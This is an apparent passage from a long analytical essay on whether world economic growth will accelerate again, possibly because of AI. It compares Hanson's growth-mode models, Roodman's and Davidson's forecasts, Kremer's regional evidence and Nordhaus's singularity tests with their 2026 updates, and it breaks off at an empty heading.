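Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how to weigh evidence from different periods. Christiano weighted periods by how many times output doubled. If growth tends to accelerate once every few doublings, a period with many doublings is more informative than a long period with few. GWP doubled a little over twice between the years 1 and 1700, but about four times between 1950 and 2026. Christiano's method therefore gives less weight to the flat premodern record and more to the lack of acceleration since 1950.

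### The case for one slow transition

Garfinkel leans towards a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, mostly for reasons that don't depend on world totals. He notes that prominent economic historians usually describe it as a change in how growth worked. One of them, Robert Allen, argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal was unusually cheap, which made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Those inventions led to further research, and growth came to depend on innovation rather than trade.

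The location of the key inventions also seems odd if population size drives discovery. Britain produced a very large share of them, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. Institutions can also hold back growth regardless of population size. In a more recent example, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of the two countries' history.

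The sources of growth changed too. Between about 200 and 1800, China's economy grew largely through new crops, land reclamation and wider markets. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited the energy supply until fossil fuels came into use.

Christiano replied that a long list of differences doesn't by itself imply a sudden change. He argued that many separate factors would have a gradual combined effect unless something made them change together. He also regarded a few centuries' difference between Europe and China as ordinary noise on a timescale of thousands of years. Garfinkel answered that China was not close behind. In one set of estimates, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

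The comparison with China counts more against treating population size as a complete explanation than against Kremer's model, which applies to the whole world or to isolated regions. Ideas could travel between Europe and China, so the model doesn't predict which would industrialise first.

A gradual process can also look like a step. Christiano pointed out that a small, fast-growing part of the world has almost no effect on the total until it becomes large, and then world growth rises quickly. Anton Howes, an economic historian, added in the comments that each new technology gives a limited boost that fades as adoption spreads. When these boosts follow one another closely, the total can look like a smooth exponential.

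### Hanson's growth modes

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from very similar plots of growth against the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth as rising roughly linearly with size. The economist Robin Hanson saw a rough staircase, in which growth stays level for a long time and then jumps.

Hanson modelled the staircase as a sum of exponentials:

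Y(t) = Y₁·2^(t/T₁) + Y₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is a growth mode with its own starting size Yᵢ and doubling time Tᵢ. A fast mode that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the whole economy.

His second version allows modes to help or replace each other. It combines two modes, x and y, as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The bigger mode comes to dominate almost at once if a is large, but very slowly if a is small. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. At 0.094, a mode a thousand times larger than the other still gets only about two-thirds of the weight.

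| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Becomes largest, sum | Doubling time, CES | Becomes largest, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | from 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | from 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson had no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seems to be there because a plain sum makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt.

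In the sum version, the industrial mode has dominated for a century, and growth should now be steady at almost 5% a year. In the CES version, which Hanson prefers, the world is only halfway through the transition. Growth should have risen from about 4% a year in 1960 to 5.7% in 2019, on its way to more than 11%. Hanson repeated in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) that the doubling time was slowly approaching six years. The CES version has the same problem as a hyperbola, because it also implies that growth should have been rising.

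### Hanson's forecast since 2000

Hanson's data end in 2000, so later growth is a fair test. He used De Long's preferred series, which includes the adjustment for new kinds of goods. To make actual growth comparable, the table adds 0.7 percentage points a year to it in Hanson's two rows, which is the adjustment's average effect since 1800. The last row uses Roodman's unadjusted series and a simple hyperbola with the constants from his fit to data up to 2000. All figures are multiples of output in 2000.

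| Model | Predicted for 2019 | Actual in 2019 | Predicted for 2026 | Actual in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sum | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Hanson's CES version | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Roodman's hyperbola | 4.9 | 2.0 | 21 | 2.5 |

The sum comes close, the CES version is a third too high by 2026, and the hyperbola is far too high. The sum would also fit less well without the adjustment, because actual output is 2.5 times its 2000 level. The fit also depends on the choice of data. A discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* uses World Bank figures to date the latest doubling of world output to 1997–2021. Adding 0.7 percentage points to annual growth would shorten that doubling time from 24 years to about 19, which is still longer than Hanson's 15.

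Hanson also ran a holdout test from 1900. The sum predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, compared with 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it had the industrial mode arriving around 2060. The two versions fit the full record almost equally well, so their fit was little indication of how much their forecasts would differ.

In his best-known forecast, Hanson assumed that the next mode would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows and how much output increases before it arrives. In the CES version, each mode's doubling time was roughly 150 to 240 times shorter than that of the mode before, counting the growth of animal brains as the first mode. Applying the same ratios to the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks for the next.

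The predicted dates of the next transition vary much more. The CES version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode serves as the guide. A different way of measuring how long modes last gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Three of these ten dates had passed before Hanson finished the paper, and the other seven are still in the future. His first announcement, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), suggested a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

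In his later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson tested his model against evidence from the distant past. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming took over, without a separate revolution 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-pointed spears that were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. But a slow build-up to farming fits a smooth curve at least as well as it fits Hanson's series of steps.

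Roodman's more basic objection is that the equation, taken literally, implies that the industrial mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors and simply grew until it became visible. Extending the 15-year mode back from 1903 gives an industrial sector worth about a millionth of a dollar in the year 1000. It makes more sense to assume that each mode began later, but the equation doesn't explain when or why.

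Steps also don't rule out an explosion. If each growth mode is much faster than the last and ends after a similar increase in output, the transitions come closer and closer together. Roodman notes that output in such a series would reach infinity at a finite date. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that replacing the curve with steps would weaken the case for rapid growth this century but not remove it. However, Hanson's pattern rests on only two or three earlier transitions.

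### Kremer's five isolated regions

Some of the best evidence for the mechanism behind the smooth curve comes from comparing separate regions rather than from world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age, around 12,000 years ago, cut several populations off from one another. Kremer found that the regions that started with more people advanced faster, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas.

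Kremer's five regions, from largest to smallest, are the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. When technology was similar everywhere, a larger area could support more people, so land area gives a rough ranking of early population. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's ranking of technology around 1500. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Next came Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, and then Tasmania, which lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang and bone needles. Collins reports in *More people, more ideas* that the larger regions were also more densely populated, a pattern that holds across all five. This suggests that larger populations had developed technology that could support more people per square kilometre.

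Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance. But larger areas also tend to have more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, which could explain the early start of farming in Eurasia even if population had no effect on ideas. Isolation may also have its own effect. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* presents Tasmania and Flinders Island as extreme cases of what happens to a small society cut off from outside contact.

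Africa may be a counterexample. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, argues that sub-Saharan Africa had a larger population than Eurasia or the Americas for most of human history, yet farming began there later than in any other region. But the population estimates come from genetic diversity, which is an unreliable guide to total population.

Even if Kremer is right about population and ideas, the comparison between regions doesn't show that growth followed a smooth curve. Hanson suggests that the chance of discovering a new growth mode could depend on the size of the economy. Larger regions would then tend to reach farming and industry first, so growth in steps would produce the same ranking of regions.

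### Parameters and missing data

Roodman's smooth curve has a simpler equation than Hanson's series of steps. It has four constants, including one for noise, while each of Hanson's versions has eight and no noise term. Hanson's average error was 1.7% or 1.8% when he fitted the logarithm of output, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola. But extra constants nearly always improve a fit. Hanson's errors also follow long waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so the data points aren't independent evidence.

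In the discussion of Garfinkel's study, Christiano argued that a model with more constants should start with a lower probability, because the value of each constant is uncertain. He also thought that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 very badly. Hanson's results partly support that second point, since a sum of three terms fitted visibly worse than a sum of four. Garfinkel gave less weight to simplicity, because he doubted that any equation with a few fixed constants could describe ten thousand years of economic change.

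A step-change model can be simpler than Hanson's. Two growth rates, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after, and a date for the change would capture most of the pattern in the population averages since 5000 BCE. Adding the transition to farming requires another rate and another date. Such a model would describe the past with few constants, but it would not predict when the next step might come.

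A fair comparison would give the smooth curve and the steps the same kind of noise and allow for errors in the old data. Roodman tested his equation against a single exponential, not against steps, and he told Garfinkel he had seen no simple theory whose equations produce growth in episodes. Better population estimates for 5000 BCE to 1500 would help most, because a hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise during that period and a step-change model doesn't. More data from after 1950 can't replace them, since the absence of acceleration could mean either that a step is complete or that growth has stopped following a smooth curve.

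## How much weight should recent decades get in a forecast?

Recent decades should dominate a forecast for the next ten or twenty years, because modern data are far better than older data and growth tends to persist. It is less clear how much weight they should get in longer forecasts. The long historical record is a good reason to treat another acceleration this century as possible, but it is of little help in predicting when one might happen.

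Growth forecasts depend heavily on how far back the data go. Economists who use data from after 1900 typically expect world income per person to grow by about 2% a year until 2100. Roodman's model, fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth and an explosion date of 2047.

### Forecasts from modern data

Low-frequency forecasting filters out business cycles and projects the slower movements that remain. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, used it to forecast average US growth over periods of 10 to 75 years. Their method allows growth to stay unusually high or low for a long time, but it assumes that the statistical behaviour of growth is stable. Davidson summarises models of this type as

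g(t) = μ + u(t)

where g is the growth rate, μ is its long-run average and u is a deviation that averages zero. Growth can wander away from μ, but it can't keep rising. Even if economists fitted such a model to data that clearly accelerated, they would get a constant long-run rate. The model can produce explosive growth only if μ is really very high and bad luck has hidden this for a century.

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) forecasts many countries together, so that information about one country improves the forecasts for others. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), covers 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Uncertainty about the next hundred years is very wide, but it mostly concerns how far growth will drift and which countries will catch up.

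Other long-range projections, including those that climate researchers use, come from growth models in which the forecaster sets the rate of technological progress, assuming it will match the average since 1900. The future workforce comes from UN projections. Part of each year's output becomes new capital, which helps produce the next year's output. Because extra capital has diminishing returns, growth in output per person eventually settles at a rate set by technology. If output is A·K^0.4·L^0.6, where A is technology, K is capital and L is labor, and A grows by 1.2% a year, that rate is 1.2/0.6, or 2%. Growth can't accelerate in these models because the forecaster has fixed the growth of A. According to Davidson, they usually give growth of 1–3% per person. A semi-endogenous projection by Kruse-Andersen gives only 0.45%, even before allowing for slower population growth.

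Experts can consider events that these equations exclude. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked economists to estimate five percentiles of average growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. No respondent's 90th percentile was above 6%.

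The survey is some of the best evidence for the standard forecast, but it has weaknesses. Respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They saw growth data for the twentieth century, but nothing about the longer record or AI. The survey also had no questions about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

A century-long average can also hide a late explosion. Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for ten. The average over the ninety years is only 4.8%, about 2.4 standard deviations above the survey's mean. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of an average at least that high is a little under 1%. By contrast, Davidson places explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations above the mean of the econometric forecasts. That figure exaggerates how unlikely explosive growth is under those forecasts, because it compares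 a century's average with a rate that growth might reach only near the century's end.

The survey's central estimate has done well so far. World income per person grew by roughly 2.2% a year from 2010 to 2026. But almost any forecast of steady growth would have done well over this period, and these years can't show whether growth will break from its trend later in the century.

### The long record as a base rate

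Roodman bases the argument for using older data on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They distinguished an inside view, based on the details of a case, from an outside view, based on what usually happened in similar cases. Someone planning a building project, for example, can add up the time each task should take or look at how long comparable projects took. Kahneman and Tversky found that adding the outside view makes forecasts more accurate.

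For the world economy, the inside view is the conventional forecast that GWP growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's outside view is based on how growth has changed in the past as the economy got larger. Growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in 10,000 years, and few people predicted either acceleration.

He adds that growth models easily produce acceleration, but produce steady growth only when economists build it in. Without a good explanation of why growth has been steady, he finds it hard to rule out that this is temporary. He also thinks that declaring a complete break with the past adds an assumption that may be unnecessary.

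Roodman claims only that comparing the outside view with the inside view may be informative, not that the outside view should override the inside one. He accepts that economic history is complex and could follow different patterns in different eras. His model also holds investment behaviour fixed, which does little harm in an economy near a steady state but is risky in one that is changing radically. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, which is a much weaker conclusion than a median date of 2047.

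The outside view is also less reliable here than in project planning. A planner can look at hundreds of finished projects, but there is only one world economy, with two or three great accelerations in its history. With so few cases, the base rate depends heavily on how the forecaster measures time.

A crude estimate of the chance of another growth transition by 2100 depends heavily on whether transitions arrive at a constant rate per year or per doubling of gross world product (GWP). Counting the farming and industrial revolutions, there have been two transitions in 12,000 years. At a constant rate per year, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. But GWP has doubled only about sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, or eight times per transition, and it will double roughly three more times by 2100 if it grows by 3% a year. At a constant rate per doubling, the chance is therefore about 30%. Two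 transitions are too few to show which method is right, but counting doublings makes more sense if economic activity produces the discoveries that lead to a transition, and counting years makes more sense if transitions depend on slow changes in institutions or climate.

### The growth multiplier model

Davidson designed the growth multiplier model to use the long record while correcting an obvious fault in Roodman's forecast, the immediate jump in growth to about 7%. Growth rises in Roodman's model partly because the economy is getting larger and partly because the model treats recent slow growth as bad luck that will end at once. Davidson's model keeps only the first effect. It starts from actual growth and projects changes based on how growth has usually changed when the economy expanded by a given factor.

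The method divides history into periods in which GWP grows by a factor of 1.6. A period can last thousands of years in antiquity and about a decade today. Average growth in each period is then divided by average growth in the period before, giving ratios that Davidson calls growth multipliers. The table applies the method to Roodman's series. The dates are approximate because they are interpolated between the series' figures, which are ten years apart.

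| Period | Length (years) | Growth (% a year) | Ratio to previous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–66 | 10 | 4.9 | – |
| 1966–77 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.87 |
| 1977–92 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 1992–2006 | 14 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| 2006–19 | 13 | 3.7 | 1.07 |

To forecast the next period, the model draws one ratio at random from the whole historical list and multiplies current growth by it. If the draw is 1.5, growth rises from 3.7% to 5.5%, and the period lasts ln(1.6)/ln(1.055), or about nine years. A second draw of 1.5 gives growth of 8.3% for six years, and so on. Repeating the whole sequence many times produces a distribution of dates at which growth first passes 30%.

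Low draws delay growth more than high draws speed it up. Two draws of 1.5 take the economy through two periods in about 15 years. Two draws of 0.74 cut growth to 2.0%, and the same expansion takes about 41 years. This is one reason the median date for growth passing 30% is as late as 2084 when draws are random from the historical list. If every draw were 1.3, roughly what a B of 0.55 implies, growth would pass 30% around 2060.

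Davidson's preferred version also makes older ratios less likely to be selected. Each time GWP halves as we go back in time, the weight falls by a tenth. This moves the median to 2093.

| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Not reached |

Explosive growth never happens in about 15% of the multiplier model's paths. Correcting for serial correlation alone accounts for 30 to 50 years of the delay, depending on period length.

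The results depend on several choices that Davidson acknowledges are somewhat arbitrary. He measures changes in growth as ratios because Roodman's equation implies that growth should change that way. Measuring them in percentage points would make the predicted date of explosive growth much later. He also adds another copy of each ratio to the list after drawing it, so a run of slow growth makes further slow growth more likely. Without this step, the median date moves only from 2093 to 2090, but the chance that explosive growth never happens falls from 15% to zero.

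The correction for serial correlation may also go too far. In Roodman's model, a shortfall in growth has no direct effect on the next period, whereas in the multiplier model it never fades. Davidson thinks the actual effect is probably somewhere in between. For example, if half of a shortfall carried over each decade, growth that was 4 percentage points below the prediction would be 2 points below it ten years later. He hasn't built such a model, but it would presumably give a median year between 2043 and 2093.

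Growth since 2019 has made the early part of the forecast less likely. Gross world product grew by about 3.0% a year from 2019 to 2026, 0.8 times the rate in the previous period. At that pace, the current period would last until about 2035. The model gave explosive growth by 2036 a 10% chance, but this would then require the growth rate to rise tenfold in a single step. In the model, growth that is a fifth lower also makes each later period about a quarter longer.

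### How much to discount older data

The next table shows how the median date changes with the discount. With a discount of 0.8, an observation's weight falls by a fifth each time GWP halves. The weights are relative to an observation from 2000. Those in the last two rows are calculated from the discount rule, because the weights Davidson prints for these rows don't match it.

| Discount | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median date, periods of 1.6 | Median date, periods of 2 |
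|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 2130 | 2090 |
| 0.75 | 42% | 18% | 2% | 2173 | 2100 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 0.7% | 2274 | 2105 |

Davidson considers discounts of 0.8 or lower unreasonable because they give the last fifty years overwhelming weight in a forecast for a much longer period. This is a judgement about how relevant older data is, and someone who thinks growth worked differently before 1900 could reasonably choose a steeper discount.

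The weights also depend on whether the discount is applied per year or per halving of GWP. The preferred version applies it per halving, so an observation from 3000 BCE keeps almost a quarter of its weight. A discount of 1% a year would give 1940 a weight of 55%, 1820 a weight of 16% and 3000 BCE practically none. Discounting by years therefore produces a forecast based almost entirely on industrial growth.

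Even a steep discount doesn't produce a forecast of slowing growth. With periods of 1.6, only four of the roughly 21 historical ratios compare periods since 1956. Those four get about a third of the total weight at a discount of 0.9 and about 60% at 0.7. The rest goes to ratios from times when growth was mostly rising.

A forecaster who uses only those four ratios gets a very different answer. On average, they show growth falling by about 7% per period, which if repeated would bring it down from 3.7% to about 2.6% by 2100, close to Roodman's inside view. Davidson likewise notes that models of this family typically imply slowing growth and an eventual plateau when fitted only to GWP since 1950.

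He also tested leaving out older data altogether. The table gives the median date of explosive growth for different starting points.

| First year of data | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Davidson warns that Roodman's model is a poor fit for series that start in 1300 or later, so the dates it forecasts from them could easily shift by decades. Still, both models give a median before 2100 only when they include data from before 1600, the least reliable part of the record.

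The data up to 1600 don't support an early explosion date by themselves either. Roodman's model, fitted only to the years from 10,000 BCE to 1600, has a B of 0.18 and a median explosion date of 2951. Starting the same series in 5000 BCE instead raises B to 0.50. The prediction of an explosion this century therefore comes from combining slow ancient growth with the rapid rise after 1600.

### After sixty years of misses

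Davidson considers the recent data only a moderate reason to distrust Roodman's model, partly because growth has recovered from earlier slowdowns. But he also finds the latest slowdown unusual because the economy has expanded so much without growth accelerating. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, when growth was slower than in the previous thousand years, the economy expanded only 1.7-fold. Since 1970 it has expanded 5.4-fold without growth accelerating. In the leading countries, growth has been roughly steady since about 1900, while output rose ten- to fifteenfold.

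The recent slowdown is short in calendar time, but for an explosive model, the more relevant measure of a slowdown's length is how much output grows during it. By that measure, the current slowdown is by far the longest departure from the model in the record, which suggests that it has a systematic cause.

Defenders of the long record often point out that growth has moved far outside its previous range before. Davidson answers people who think 30% growth is too extreme to consider by noting that 0.3% and 3% were also unprecedented when the world first reached them. This is a good reply to anyone who calls such a rise impossible, but it is weaker support for a rise by 2100, because growth took about 500 years to go from 0.3% to 3%.

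The pattern usually cited to show that explosive growth is imminent, in which each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes much less time than the last, failed several decades before the postwar slowdown began. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years, almost thirteen times as long as the next rise, to 3%. If the interval had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

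Extending recent growth has also failed in the past. GWP grew by 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913. At that rate it would have risen about ninefold from 1913 to 2019, but it actually rose about 27-fold. A hyperbola that starts from the same growth rate in 1913, with B at 0.55, reaches infinity around 2000, even though that value of B comes from a fit that includes the twentieth century. This test gives no reason to trust either method completely over a century.

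The case for giving recent decades more weight is much clearer over shorter horizons. Since 1980, a forecast that growth would stay about the same would have been more accurate than Roodman's equation in every decade. The equation therefore shouldn't determine expectations for the 2030s unless specific evidence shows that the feedback between output and growth is returning.

### What critics and defenders add

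The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises both Davidson's forecast and the 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. It argues that economists who fit growth models to historical data are often doing little more than curve fitting, and that returns measured today may not hold under very different conditions. It expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that the world could sustain growth of 30% a year.

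The objection about curve fitting is fair, but it applies equally to models that use only data since 1900, because they also assume that a pattern from one set of conditions will hold under another.

The dispute with Erdil and Besiroglu also shows that relying on modern data doesn't automatically favour slow growth. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly research gets harder, which are based on twentieth-century data. On those estimates, the Foundation for American Innovation explains, better technology adds 0.32 to the returns from expanding capital and AI labour. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the total exceeds 1, which requires direct returns above 0.68. The critic replies that the 0.32 would shrink towards zero as AI workers multiplied. Both sides start from recent evidence but disagree about whether it would still apply after such a large increase in AI workers.

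The long record can also be relevant even if growth didn't follow a smooth curve. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that growth has changed greatly before, whether gradually or in steps, so forecasts of transformative AI don't need exceptionally strong evidence just because they break with a long period of constant growth. This is a reasonable use of the old data because it relies only on the fact that growth was once much slower, which is well established.

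Davidson takes a similar position, which he calls the ignorance story. If we don't understand why growth rose for thousands of years or why it has been steady since 1900, we shouldn't be confident that either pattern will continue. He would therefore give some weight to both patterns, relying more on recent data for the near future and more on the long-run data for distant dates.

Ignorance doesn't determine how much weight each record should get, however, and Davidson's own forecast gives very little to unexplained acceleration. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, adding that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He thought there was a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job would arrive by 2080, and a 60% chance of explosive growth if it did, which together contribute about 27 percentage points to his forecast. If such AI didn't arrive, he put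 the chance of explosive growth at only 2%, though he thought 5–10% could also be reasonable. At 2%, growth without such AI contributes about one point.

AI has advanced rapidly since 2021, so the 45% is out of date. The forecast's structure is still useful because it separates two uses of the long record. The record supports most of the 30% when used as evidence that growth can accelerate if output produces more workers and ideas, but almost none of it when used as a trend to extend without such a cause.

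## Do the latest data show growth speeding up again?

World growth has not sped up. It remains between 3% and 3.5% a year, slightly below its average since 2000. Growth in the United States has been stronger recently. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while companies spent heavily on AI data centres, but one quarter is weak evidence that growth is speeding up. So far, AI has also affected GDP more through data centre spending and rising share prices than through higher productivity.

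A mild acceleration could take decades to show up clearly in GWP, so economists also look for earlier signs, such as a rising share of income going to owners of capital.

### How many years would it take to notice?

If trend growth is 3% and annual growth keeps its postwar standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, growth will reach 4.5% by chance in about one year in seven.

Suppose an observer wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real acceleration. Let e be the number of percentage points by which trend growth exceeds 3% in a given year. The observer has enough data after n years if

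e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ² ≥ (2.487 × 1.4)² ≈ 12.1

The factor 2.487 comes from the two chosen probabilities. If growth jumps to 4% and stays there, each year adds 1 to the sum, so the observer needs 13 years of data. The last column of the table assumes, as a rough guess, a correlation of 0.3 between one year's growth and the next.

| Trend growth, starting from 3% | After ten years | Years needed if years are independent | Years needed if growth persists |
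|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 4% and stays there | 4.0% | 13 | 23 |
| Rises by 0.1 points a year | 4.0% | 15 | 19 |
| Follows a hyperbola with B = 0.55 | 3.6% | 20 | 24 |
| Rises by 0.5 points a year | 8% | 5 | 6 |
| Rises by 1 point a year | 13% | 3 | 4 |

These figures are optimistic because they depend on knowing the normal growth rate and the shape of the acceleration in advance. Even with that knowledge, a mild acceleration that began in 2023 would probably not be clear in GWP until at least the mid-2030s. The data can already rule out a fast acceleration, such as a rise of one percentage point a year from 3% in 2022, which would have brought growth to 7% in 2026.

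### Why substitution matters

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a set of tests for whether information technology is about to make growth accelerate sharply. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year, somewhat below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The tests come from a model in which output depends on information capital, such as computers and software, and on labour, which stands for all other inputs:

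growth of output = α·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)·(growth of L)

Here K is the amount of information capital, A is its quality and L is labour. The weight α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy, it equals capital's share of income.

How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ% more capital per worker. When σ is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on capital as it gets cheaper, so α rises towards 1. Growth then keeps accelerating, because it depends almost entirely on an input that the economy can produce for itself. When σ is below 1, α falls towards zero and growth slows to the rate at which labour grows, however fast computers improve. When σ is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate.

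Even when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above 1, growth can take a long time to accelerate. Nordhaus's 2015 working paper simulates an economy in which σ is 1.25, labour is constant and the quality of capital improves by 10% a year. Growth rises sharply after about 70 years, passing 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. With this σ, raising the share from one-third to 80% requires about 33,000 times as much quality-adjusted capital per worker.

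In this singularity, output remains finite at every date, but growth is superexponential. Once α is close to 1, the growth rate itself grows by about 10% a year. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that make capital more productive, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. This model doesn't need σ to be above 1, so evidence of a low σ would not rule out every kind of explosive growth.

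Total growth would also speed up if consumers spent a growing share of their income on goods whose productivity was rising quickly. Nordhaus checked up to 90 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 onward and found that spending had tended to shift slightly away from these goods. For a smaller group of well-measured industries, this shift lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

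### The results of Nordhaus's tests

The table gives the results of the six production tests in the 2015 version, all for the United States. Rows with three figures cover 1960–1990, 1990–2000 and 2000 to 2012 or 2013.

| Sign of acceleration | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with no rise after 1990 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive; reaches 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years |
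| Capital prices falling faster relative to wages | Fell by 1.4%, 1.5% and 0.5% a year | Negative |
| Rapidly rising ratio of capital to output | Fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | Software rose from 0.7% of private capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive; more than 100 years away |
| Faster wage growth | 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.1% a year | Negative |

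The 2021 version replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with two others. The first is whether σ is above 1, but most estimates are too close to 1 to tell. The second is whether official statistics are missing a growing amount of productivity growth, and Nordhaus found no sign of this up to 2014.

Nordhaus concluded in a 2021 article that the singularity was not near. This result describes the economy before generative AI, since the capital-stock data file he released with the article dates from June 2014.

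Even the positive result for information capital was weak. Information processing equipment fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012. With software included, the share hardly changed, going from 5.2% to 5.3%. Most of the rise in Nordhaus's broader measure came from research and development and other intellectual property.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. Both points are reasonable. The tests show that the American economy did not resemble the early stages of this model, but they don't show that growth can't accelerate this century.

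### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's six tests from 2021 every month: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the test of σ and the test for missing productivity growth because regular data are hard to get. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but once production depends almost entirely on capital, each machine should produce increasing output, which lowers the ratio, so his negative result on that test is weak evidence against a singularity.

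The tracker has twelve indicators, including new ones such as interest rates and energy use. For each one, the lab fits a trend to pre-2020 data, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what might have happened next if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. An actual value higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95% as strong evidence. The results on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

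| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital |

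Six of the twelve indicators show mild or strong evidence, compared with about two expected by chance if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. But the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so one that continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this method deliberately because it treats a persistent trend as evidence too. Both indicators with strong evidence continue old trends, so neither shows that anything changed when generative AI arrived.

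A data-centre boom could explain most of the mild evidence, even if AI does little to raise productivity. Data centres use electricity and contain many computers, and heavy investment in an economy with few idle workers pushes up interest rates. The interest-rate rating is also borderline, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still listed it as neutral in June.

The share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers is particularly useful for judging whether AI could restore the old feedback between output and labour. This share covers the product's whole supply chain, so a share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

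### American output and productivity

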